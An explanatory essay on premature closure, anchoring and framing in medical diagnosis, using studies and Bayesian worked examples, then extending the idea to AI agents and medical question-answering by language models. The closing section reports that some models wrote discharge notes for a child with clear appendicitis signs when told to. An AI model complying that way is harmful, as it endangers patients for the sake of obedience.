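# Premature closure in AI agents and the remedies tested in medicine

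## What does it mean to close a question too early?

Premature closure means accepting a conclusion before gathering or weighing the evidence that could overturn it. The term is best known from research on medical diagnosis, and *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) gives its motto as "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops". An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly reasoning, using tools and reading the results. It can make a similar mistake by settling on one reading of its task in the first few minutes and then building hours of work on it.

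*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a case that shows how premature closure happens. The first screen gives the history of a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen, which he puts down to stress. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether the disease is active. He also smokes and drinks heavily. The second screen gives the physical examination, which finds spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels) on the chest, a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. The third gives blood tests, which show raised liver values. The patient has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but the researchers expected students who got the diagnosis wrong to choose recurrent prostate cancer.

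The old cancer is a salient distracting finding, which is a striking detail that suggests a wrong diagnosis. Such details made the students less accurate. The cancer history is true and is a good reason to consider cancer, but a student who sees it on the first screen may then give too little weight to the liver findings.

### Four terms that are easy to mix up

A student who settles on a diagnosis of cancer after the first screen and skims the other two has closed the question too early. The evidence against cancer was one click away, but the student did not weigh it.

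Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information or the first estimate. A student whose first guess is cancer may read every line of the case and still overestimate the chance of cancer. The anchor need not be relevant. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that random numbers can shift people's estimates, and they suggest testing doctors with an uninformative anchor, such as the patient's place in the day's queue.

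Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. A student with this bias might order a blood test for prostate cancer but no scan of the liver, or blame the tumour for the swollen ankles. Such a student can do a lot of work and appear thorough, which is one reason confirmation bias is harder to spot than a failure to keep looking.

Framing is different because it starts outside the reasoner. A frame is a description of the situation, usually supplied by someone else, that shapes how the reasoner reads what follows. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a scan request that reads "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease". A radiologist who then finds a mass in the bowel may take it for Crohn's, an inflammatory disease, and not consider cancer. In emergency care, the handover from one team to the next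 has the same effect, according to *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025). Most frames are useful, and a hospital could not run without handovers, but a wrong frame, even one line long, can give the reasoner an anchor, a belief to confirm and an excuse to stop looking.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps distinguish these errors. Doctors can update a diagnosis most easily by using odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, with three patients who have the disease for every seven who don't. Each new finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

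*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an Institute of Medicine chapter on probability in diagnosis, gives the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart under exertion. About 70% of patients with coronary artery disease have an abnormal result, compared with about 15% of those without it, a ratio of 4.67. If a patient had a 30% probability of disease before the test, an abnormal result multiplies the odds by that ratio, from 0.43 to 2, which raises the probability to 67%.

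Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of having diagnosis A, and a colleague has already written "A" on the chart. This colleague writes "A" for 70% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so the label has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. It raises the odds of A to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. Then two findings come in against A, each present in 20% of patients with A and 80% of patients without it, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Together they divide the odds by 16, which lowers the probability to about 9%. Without the colleague's label, the same findings would have lowered the probability from 30% to about 3%.

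| Reader | Probability of A before the contrary findings | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the label, weighs both findings fully | 30% | 3% |
| Sees the label, weighs everything correctly | 60% | 9% |
| Stops at the label | 60% | 60% |
| Reads each contrary finding at half strength | 60% | 27% |
| Gives the label too much weight, then weighs both findings fully | 86% | 27% |

The reader who stops at the label shows premature closure. The reader on the fourth line shows confirmation bias, giving each contrary finding a ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so two findings count only as much as one should. The reader on the last line is anchored, giving the label a ratio of 14, four times the correct value, but weighing the rest of the evidence correctly.

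These last two readers finish on the same number, so nobody could tell them apart from the final diagnosis alone. Martínez and Martínez make much the same complaint about real experiments. They discuss a study in which a patient suggests a serious diagnosis and the doctor is drawn towards it. They argue that either error could explain this result, because the researchers did not record what the doctors suspected before the patient spoke. Recording which tests the doctors then ask for would also help, since a lopsided choice of tests suggests confirmation bias.

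The multiplication assumes that the accuracy of each item does not depend on the results of the others, and *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that this assumption is seldom checked in practice. It may well fail for a colleague's label. If the colleague wrote "A" after reading the same history that gave the 30% in the first place, the label adds next to nothing, and multiplying by 3.5 counts the history twice. The full factor of 3.5 is justified only if the colleague saw or knew something that the reader does not.

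### A bias, or the result of one?

Researchers disagree about whether premature closure is a cognitive bias. Amoretti and Lalumera classify it as one, as do Awanzo and Thompson. Al Essa and colleagues instead regard it as a consequence of doctors' confidence in an early, wrong idea: "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." They also blame limited knowledge, since doctors who know which findings distinguish two similar diseases seem to resist the misleading information.

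In *The stories the data can tell*, a reply to their experiment, Norman (2026) goes further and asks whether the students did anything irrational at all. To a student, the old cancer is one more fact about the patient, and a machine applying Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the multiplication above, would also raise its probability of cancer in response.

Norman is right up to a point, as the invented patient shows. A false label raises even a perfect reasoner's estimate from 3% to 9%. Anyone who listens to colleagues will sometimes be misled this much, and training should not try to prevent it. But the label would not raise that estimate to 60%. The order of the evidence provides another check, because multiplication gives the same answer whichever item comes first. A reader who is swayed more by a misleading detail when it comes early is therefore not simply following Bayes' theorem. Norman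 accepts that order would not affect his machine, though he considers its effect on the students' results small.

Premature closure can be defined without settling its cause, because the definition describes only what the reasoner left undone. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If closing early is a habit of mind, it makes sense to teach people to notice when they are doing it, but if it results from misleading information and limited knowledge, improving what people are told and what they know is a more promising place to start.

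### When stopping early is right

A question is closed too early when the missing evidence could change what happens next. Leaving a test undone isn't enough to make closure premature, because every diagnosis leaves some test undone.

Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who does not have it does a harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is above H / (H + B). If the benefit is 19 times the harm, this treatment threshold is 5%. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts treating malaria, which doctors may do even when the disease is not very probable, with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis.

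A test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this into a rule that also accounts for the test's risks and errors. The doctor should neither test nor treat below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. For example, a patient with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment at either figure, so they can skip the test.

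By this standard, the reader who stopped at 60% may have done nothing wrong. The two contrary findings would have lowered the probability of A to 9%. If A is worth treating at 5%, the treatment would still have gone ahead, but if A is worth treating only above 50%, stopping at 60% is a serious error.

The rule can mislead a doctor who applies it to one test at a time. If the threshold for treatment is 20%, the first contrary finding lowers the probability from 60% to 27%, which is still high enough to treat, and only the second lowers it below the threshold. A doctor who considers each test separately will order neither, because neither alone could change the decision, even though two contrary findings together would.

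Acting on a diagnosis is different from believing it. Amoretti and Lalumera defend early closure where the suspected disease already calls for urgent action, as with a heart attack, or where the treatment is safe, as with antibiotics for ear pain and fever. They do not claim that the diagnosis is likely to be true in these cases. A doctor who gives the antibiotic can, and often should, keep the question open.

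Clinicians can form an idea early without closing the question too early. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians and students work through cases with actors playing the patients, and published the results in a book in 1978. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reviews this work together with a parallel project at McMaster University in Canada. Both clinicians and students had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and spent the rest of the encounter testing them. The experts' first ideas were better than the students', though they came no faster and were no more numerous. The accuracy of the first ideas strongly predicted the final conclusion. Sprafka (1973) had already found in her doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, that it made little difference whether people formed their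 first hypothesis early or late. Telling doctors not to form early hypotheses would therefore ask them to give up something that experts do well, when the risk lies in how they handle a first idea that is wrong.

### How an agent comes to build on its own conclusions

An agent also starts with a first idea, and the way it works makes that idea persist. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies a simple, typical agent that answers questions that often need facts from several documents. At each step, the model writes a thought ("I need to find out where this person was born") and then an action, such as a search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next thought. The loop runs until the model ends it or reaches 25 steps.

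The model's context is the text it receives at a given step. In this agent, the context consists of the instructions, the question, and every earlier thought, action and result. The model itself does not change between steps, so any information carried over from step 3 to step 10 has to be in the context.

An agent's earlier conclusions become part of its later input. Suppose an agent is looking for the fault in a program and writes at step 3 that the database settings are wrong. At step 4 that sentence sits in the context next to the error messages and test results, and nothing marks it as a guess. The agent searches the database settings, finds something slightly odd, as one usually can, and adds that to the context too. Mehta and Datta write that a wrong early choice can steer every later use of a tool, and that the outcome may be coherent but incorrect. *DeepRewind* (2026), which deals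 with agents that write research reports, adds that claims, plans and pieces of draft text can depend on one early commitment. Deleting the original sentence is then not enough to undo it.

In the worked example, the danger is counting the same evidence more than once. A reasoner at 60% who meets the label "A" again, and takes it for fresh evidence with the same ratio of 3.5, moves to 84%. A third time makes it 95%, though the reasoner has learned nothing new about the patient. Agents do not do this calculation, and experiments are needed to show how far their behaviour resembles it. But there is a plausible reason to expect some resemblance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next piece of text given the text before it. After a page of mistakes, another mistake is a likely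 continuation. In a simple adding task, they found that earlier mistakes did make later ones more likely, although this largely did not happen in models that reason at length before answering.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday example of premature closure. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model keeps proposing the same failed repair. The user gives up, opens a new session with the same model, and gets a repair that works, though only the context has changed.

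A frame supplied by the instructions or the user's description of the task has an even stronger position, because it stays at the top of the context at every step. If it is false, the agent reads each later result after that false account. The contrary evidence also stays in the context, and the agent can reread it at any step. In this respect it is better off than a doctor who saw the blood results yesterday and has half forgotten them.

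An agent, like a physician, can settle on an answer early without being at fault. Mehta and Datta use the term "premature commitment" only when settling early shuts out a useful revision, and they stress that an agent can settle just as firmly on a right answer as on a wrong one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies how groups of agents fail, similarly lists premature closure, where agents stop although evidence is missing, separately from "anchor-driven lock-in", where an early answer fixes the group's course.

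The treatment threshold also applies to AI agents. Another search takes little effort and opening the wrong document does little harm, so an agent can reasonably act on a hunch about which document to open. Deleting files or logging in to someone else's computer can do more harm, so the agent should be more certain first. If the harm of acting wrongly is 19 times the benefit of acting rightly, the formula gives a threshold of 95%, and an agent that is only 60% sure should keep looking.

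## How strong is the evidence that premature closure causes misdiagnosis?

Doctors who miss a diagnosis have often stopped looking too soon, but it is hard to show that stopping caused the mistake. Doctors who stop early are often right, and reviewers usually know how a case ended before they judge the doctor's reasoning. Experiments and hospital records provide a better test, because researchers can compare similar cases in which doctors started with different information.

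### Reviews of past mistakes

In a frequently cited study, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. The errors came to light through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

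Seven of the errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the reviewers counted 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. System problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and problems in thinking to 74%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty knowledge was uncommon. But when a case has about six causes, the count cannot show whether removing one of them would have prevented the error.

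Later studies also found that failures of judgement were common, but their findings differ on how often gaps in knowledge contribute. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, Gandhi and colleagues (2006) reviewed closed malpractice claims from outpatient care and found failures of judgement in 79% of 181 errors and gaps in knowledge in 48%. The most common breakdown, in 55% of the errors, was a failure to order an appropriate test. Doctors might skip a test because the question seems settled or because they do not know the test is needed.

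In *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022) asked doctors in Japan to recall their most memorable diagnostic error in an emergency room and choose its cause from a list of ten biases. Lack of knowledge was not an option. Among 387 doctors, the most common choices were overconfidence (22.5%) and confirmation bias (21.2%). Anchoring came fourth at 11.4%, and premature closure was less common. The list's wording may partly explain premature closure's low ranking. It defined anchoring as sticking to one's first idea without considering other possibilities, and premature closure as ceasing to think after making a diagnosis, so a doctor could have put the same mistake under either heading.

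All three counts include only mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether premature closure causes errors or is just common. Suppose doctors close early in 80% of all their cases, and doing so doesn't affect their accuracy. A reviewer who collects 100 errors will find premature closure in about 80 of them. To show that it does harm, researchers would need to compare how often doctors are wrong when they close early with how often they are wrong when they do not.

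### The problem of hindsight

Knowing that a case ended badly can also change how people judge the reasoning behind it. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight written cases and asked which biases from a list each case showed. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians all belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they should have been good at this task, although Zwaan and colleagues made it harder by choosing ambiguous cases.

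The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They agreed on which biases were present little or no more than would be expected by chance. Their agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hindsight is a serious problem for the earlier counts. Graber and colleagues knew that every case they reviewed had gone wrong, and Gandhi's reviewers knew how each lawsuit had ended. Graber's definition of an error, quoted in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), even relies on hindsight, since reviewers judge a diagnosis "from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". Under some later definitions, reviewers instead judge whether the doctor missed an opportunity,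 given the evidence available at the time. That is fairer to the doctor, but the reviewer usually still knows the outcome.

Reviewers can agree about premature closure if they train together and use explicit criteria. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, studied 25 Australian doctors in their first year after medical school. The doctors treated a mannequin in 70 simulated emergencies, while actors played the staff and prompted them to explain their thinking. Two assessors practised on ten recordings before scoring the videos. They judged premature closure by whether the doctor had failed to consider a thorough range of diagnoses and had fixed early on a striking feature, and they agreed well.

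The assessors found premature closure in 79% of the 70 sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57. At least 42 sessions must therefore have had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. The doctors may have been lucky, or the cases may have been easy enough for a quick answer to be right. Either way, a reviewer who found a similar rate of premature closure among misdiagnosed patients would have no grounds for blaming the errors on it.

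### A line in the triage note

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit before a doctor sees them. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) used this record to study the effect of framing on real patients. The study analysed 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart does not pump blood well enough, and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

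In 4,392 of these visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Ly and colleagues compared these patients with others in the study who saw the same doctor but whose notes did not mention heart failure, adjusting for differences in age, medical history and some signs of a clot.

| Result, after adjustment | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
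|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Patients who had a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Patients who got a diagnosis of embolism during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Patients who got one within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row is the most important because it shows that embolisms turned up about equally often in both groups over the next 30 days. Doctors would have been right to test less if a mention of heart failure had been a good sign that the patient did not have a clot. The similar rates suggest that they reacted to a mention that was of little or no use in judging the risk of a clot. They ordered more tests for the disease mentioned in the note and fewer for the alternative. Ly and colleagues call this anchoring, although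 such a lopsided choice of tests also fits confirmation bias.

Patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure in their notes had more severe heart failure and fewer signs of a clot than the others. For example, 14% had a heart rate above 100, compared with 21% of the others. Adjustment can't account for relevant signs missing from the data, such as coughing up blood. The 30-day figures are also too imprecise to rule out a risk of embolism about a fifth lower in the first group. A difference that size might justify part of the roughly one-third drop in testing.

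The study was large, but its evidence for delayed diagnosis rests on a small number of patients. Among patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, doctors found only 2 of 43 embolisms during the visit, compared with 231 of 1,081 among the others. At the second group's rate, they would have found about 9 of the 43, a difference of roughly seven patients. Some clots may also have formed after the visit. Ly and colleagues do not know whether any delay harmed a patient, and they think anchoring probably accounts for only a small share of delayed diagnoses.

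They also could not tell whether the note itself influenced the doctors. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may have told the doctor the same thing. The frame would then have come from the patient, and changing what nurses write would not remove it.

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving different doctors the same facts in different words. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, did this with 39 emergency physicians and a written case of pulmonary embolism. One version put familiar clues first and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same facts through the text and used plainer descriptions such as "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110 bpm". Some physicians had 62 seconds to read the case, and others had no time limit. All then listed their top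 three diagnoses.

The wording affected whether physicians listed pulmonary embolism at all (p = 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 100 experiments). Among the 32 who listed it, those who had read the textbook version were much more likely to put it first. The time limit had no clear effect on whether they listed it, but the sample was too small to rule one out. A second case, about a different lung disease, was unusable because only 9% of the physicians identified the disease.

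In this experiment, the stronger frame pointed towards the case's intended diagnosis. The result shows that how a case is presented can change the diagnosis, but not that framing usually makes diagnoses worse.

### How a suggestion changes what doctors see

A suggested diagnosis can also change which signs a doctor notices. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists X-ray films with short clinical histories. Each history suggested that the patient either was healthy or had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. For the difficult films, the researchers invented the histories and balanced them so that each kind accompanied films of both sick and healthy patients. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported seeing.

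Vicki LeBlanc studied this effect in her doctoral thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features* (2000), and again in *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002). In the thesis experiments, participants looked at photographs of patients or at electrocardiograms after LeBlanc suggested either the correct diagnosis or a plausible alternative. The suggestion changed how likely they were to report relevant signs and how they interpreted ambiguous ones.

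LeBlanc then suggested a second, competing diagnosis. This had a large effect on the participants' conclusions, but it did not lead them to reinterpret the signs. So after a handover, a doctor might abandon a colleague's diagnosis but still rely on a description of the patient that the diagnosis had distorted.

A suggested diagnosis can have a large effect even when nobody claims it is right. In an earlier experiment by LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks, medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) rated how plausible a given diagnosis was before making their own. *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006) reports that this step shifted the probability of accepting the suggested diagnosis by 20% to 70%. The diseases were fairly well known, and the photographs of them came from medical textbooks.

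Knowing the alternatives does not necessarily protect people from being swayed by a suggested diagnosis. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught students to recognise ten diagnoses from electrocardiograms and then suggested a diagnosis for each new recording. Some students knew that the answer was one of three named possibilities, while others had to consider all ten. The suggestion strongly influenced the features students reported, and narrowing the list did not weaken this influence.

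Doctors can also distort information when nobody has suggested a diagnosis to them. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) builds on earlier measurements showing that doctors interpret new information in favour of the diagnosis they are leaning towards. A doctor who does this may read every test result and still fail to weigh the evidence properly.

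### Timing students as they read

These experiments show that early information can sway a diagnosis, but they do not measure whether anyone stopped looking. Al Essa and colleagues tried to measure this by timing medical students as they read cases. Students should spend less time on the rest of a case if a misleading detail makes them settle on a diagnosis, and more if it makes them hesitate between two.

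The researchers recruited 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun their clinical training. Each student diagnosed 12 different written cases based on real patients. Four cases contained no salient distracting finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The version of each case varied between students. Students could take as long as they liked over each of the three screens. A computer recorded the time, which the researchers divided by the number of words. Two experts scored each diagnosis 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong.

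| Average result | No distracting finding | Late distracting finding | Early distracting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Share of answers naming the disease that the finding suggests | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reading time per word, in seconds | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

Accuracy fell by about 38% with a late distracting finding and 59% with an early one, and both falls were statistically significant. (The article's text gives 36% and 61%, which do not match its table.) Students also named the misleading disease more than twice as often, so the finding steered them toward that disease as well as any general confusion it caused.

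However, the difference in accuracy between early and late distracting findings was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that distracting findings reduce accuracy, but only weak evidence that early ones reduce it more.

Reading time was significantly shorter than normal only when the distracting finding came early. The reduction was 11%, or about eight seconds for a 150-word case. It was largest for the physical examination, at 16%, which fits the idea that students paid less attention after forming a wrong first impression. But the average reading time with a late finding was exactly halfway between normal and the average with an early one. Al Essa and colleagues do not report comparing early and late findings directly, so they have not shown that the finding's position affected reading time.

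Shorter reading times are also hard to interpret. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students with confirmation bias might keep reading mainly to verify their first idea. They compare average times for the three kinds of case but do not report whether the students who read fastest were the ones who chose the misleading diagnosis. Premature closure is therefore a plausible explanation for the errors, but the experiment does not establish it.

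The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Students were asked to imagine a busy emergency room and told, "Try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct." They were also asked not to compromise accuracy, but anyone who took the advice on speed and first impressions seriously had a reason to settle on a diagnosis early. Al Essa and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with less time pressure.

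### Could a perfect reasoner make the same mistake?

In a reply published in August 2026, Norman challenges the evidence from the fall in accuracy, arguing that a Bayesian machine would also shift towards the misleading disease. He tested this by using AI to model a diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and says the result supported his argument, but he gives no figures.

A perfect reasoner can shift towards the misleading disease and still give the right answer if the other evidence is strong enough. Suppose the patient's history of prostate cancer multiplies the odds of recurrent cancer over cirrhosis by four. An experienced doctor who recognises the signs of liver disease might favour cirrhosis by 18 to 1 before considering the history and by 4.5 to 1 afterwards, and so still get the diagnosis right. A student who only half recognises those signs might favour cirrhosis by 2 to 1 before considering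 the history and cancer by 2 to 1 afterwards. The student gets the diagnosis wrong, even though both have used the history correctly.

Lower accuracy alone therefore does not show that the students reasoned badly. Al Essa and colleagues recorded one diagnosis for each case and did not ask how likely the students thought it was, so their results cannot show whether the students gave the distracting finding too much weight.

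The same objection applies to an experiment with more experienced doctors. Arzy and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading one detail*, gave 51 hospital doctors ten cases, each with a single misleading detail. The doctors were wrong 90% of the time, compared with 30% when the researchers left the detail out. The effect is large, but we can't say how much of it was unreasonable without knowing how much weight the doctors should have given the detail.

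Varying the order of the findings is a better test, because order would not affect Norman's machine. The students were less accurate when the distracting finding came first, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This result therefore doesn't rule out Norman's explanation, although a larger experiment might.

The reading times are harder to reconcile with his argument. His machine uses every finding in the case, whereas the students seem to have paid less attention to later findings after an early distraction. Time is valuable, they had been told to hurry, and a sensible person who is already fairly sure may stop reading. That might make it reasonable to leave evidence unweighed, but it doesn't show that the students weighed it. Saving eight seconds also seems a poor reason to risk missing a serious disease when the evidence is so easily available.

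Norman's objection is weaker against the other studies. Monick and Zhang's physicians received the same facts in both versions, so a perfect reasoner who understood the terms would have reached the same diagnosis both times. In the emergency records, the mention of heart failure was not detectably associated with the eventual rate of embolism, so it gave physicians little reason to test less.

His own experiment with radiologists also points to a problem he does not address in his reply. A clinical history can reasonably change the probability of bronchiolitis, and may help a radiologist interpret a faint shadow on the film. But a radiologist who sees the shadow as abnormal because of the history, and then treats the shadow as independent support for the diagnosis, is counting the history twice, which a perfect reasoner would not do.

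### Biases or missing knowledge?

This argument is part of a wider dispute about why doctors make diagnostic errors. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, is a leading advocate of the view that biases cause many of them. After taking charge of an emergency department in 1990, he began listing the errors he saw there and trying to group them. In a paper on checklists, Ely, Graber and Croskerry explain that doctors do most of their work through fast, automatic thinking, which is useful but prone to error, and that doctors can become overconfident when a situation seems familiar. On this view, a doctor may know enough to make the right diagnosis but fail to use that knowledge.

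Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Silvia Mamede put more weight on missing knowledge as a cause of misdiagnosis. A doctor who knows that spider naevi and an irregular liver point to cirrhosis has a reason to doubt a suggested diagnosis of cancer. Schmidt and Mamede helped time the students, and Mamede has led a trial that taught the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

The students' results fit this view. They scored only 0.27 out of 1 even without a distracting finding. When a distracting finding came early, about a third of their answers named the misleading disease, but around half were wrong in some other way. Limited knowledge can explain those other errors more easily than biased reasoning about the distracting finding can.

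Bloch, Hofer and colleagues found further support in a computer simulation in which participants diagnosed nerve damage in the hand by testing sensation. Participants gathered at least as much information before wrong diagnoses as before correct ones, and those who knew more were more accurate. If premature closure had been the main cause of error, wrong diagnoses should have followed shorter searches. But the task involved only one kind of test, and a doctor facing a complicated illness has many more ways to leave something out.

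Counts of past errors seem to favour Croskerry's side. Graber and colleagues rarely found faulty knowledge, and Martínez and Martínez say that reviews more often blame premature closure and related biases than a lack of knowledge. But these counts depend on reviewers' ability to recognise biases, which Zwaan and colleagues question. Reviewers may also find it easier to see that a doctor failed to consider a disease than to find out what the doctor knew about it.

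Experiments offer stronger evidence that general knowledge is not enough. Arzy's doctors correctly diagnosed 70% of the cases that lacked the misleading detail, so they knew a good deal about the diseases, but most gave the wrong answer when the detail was present. In the Australian simulations, all the doctors knew how the relevant conditions present, but the assessors still saw frequent premature closure.

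Hannah and Brooks tested how a suggestion affects people who have learned a subject thoroughly. They invented four kinds of animal, each with a characteristic body, tail and number of legs, and taught volunteers to tell them apart. By the end, the volunteers classified more than 90% of the training pictures correctly. The researchers then showed them new pictures and asked, for example, "How likely is it that this item is a ramus?" before the volunteers chose a category.

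The suggestion still affected their answers, even though the pictures were clear and the volunteers had plenty of time. The experimenters suggested a wrong but plausible animal for 12 pictures and the correct one for another 12. Volunteers who later said they had relied on lists of features chose that wrong animal for an average of 3.3 of the 12 pictures after the wrong suggestion and 2.2 of the 12 after the correct one. This difference of about ten percentage points is much smaller than the effects in many of the medical experiments. Limited knowledge may therefore make people easier to mislead, but it may not be the only reason a suggestion works.

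Some errors don't fit either explanation well. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman showed photographs of patients to medical students and experts, and both groups often missed signs that were supposed to be obvious. When the researchers described the signs in words, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% in both groups. The participants evidently knew what many of the signs meant but had not noticed them.

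Each side can also explain away evidence too easily. If a misleading detail fools an experienced doctor, supporters of the knowledge explanation can say the doctor lacked the particular knowledge needed to resist it. Supporters of the bias explanation can say that a poorly informed doctor who makes the same mistake should have kept looking. A fairer test would measure what doctors know about the findings that distinguish the possible diagnoses before they see the case, then record which evidence they examine and how their estimates of each diagnosis's probability change.

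## Do AI models and agents settle too early in controlled tests?

AI models often answer when they should hold back. There is weaker evidence that agents stick to an early idea, and some findings suggest the opposite. Models are in one respect easier to study than doctors, because researchers can give a model the same case many times, change a single line, and see every document it opened.

### Questions with no right answer

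*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of US medical licensing exams, and the second was 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The researchers deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate.

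They also tried two sets of open-ended questions: 861 conversations selected from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria, and 191 queries that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the average share of cases in which the five models answered when they should not have, with the lowest and highest shares in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
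|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 71% (55–81%) | 48% (29–65%) |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 70% (53–82%) | 48% (34–66%) |
| HealthBench conversations | 30% (21–45%) | 23% (16–38%) |
| Queries designed to provoke unsafe answers | 78% (59–91%) | 65% (51–82%) |

The multiple-choice rates are high, but an exam question is not much like an unfinished diagnosis, because there is no more evidence to gather. A model may have weighed every finding before picking the least bad option, as people do in exams. The result shows that models tend not to reject all the choices, which is a narrower fault than failing to look for evidence.

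The HealthBench conversations are closer to real practice because the model could ask the patient for more information. The 30% average includes 250 questions that already contained enough information, where answering directly was correct. Without them, the average rises to about 42%. The models did worst when a question lacked important details but did not sound dangerous, answering too soon 81% of the time on average. When the missing details might have pointed to an emergency, they answered too soon 19% of the time.

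Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to signs of danger but not to missing information. That may be right, but some of the 81% is probably harmless, because for low-risk questions they counted any direct answer without a request for clarification as premature closure. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Acting on little information can be reasonable if the advice is safe, as the treatment threshold allows.

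Some of the provoked failures look more like obedience than premature closure. One query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. Models sometimes failed to act on a correct diagnosis, naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still writing the discharge notes.

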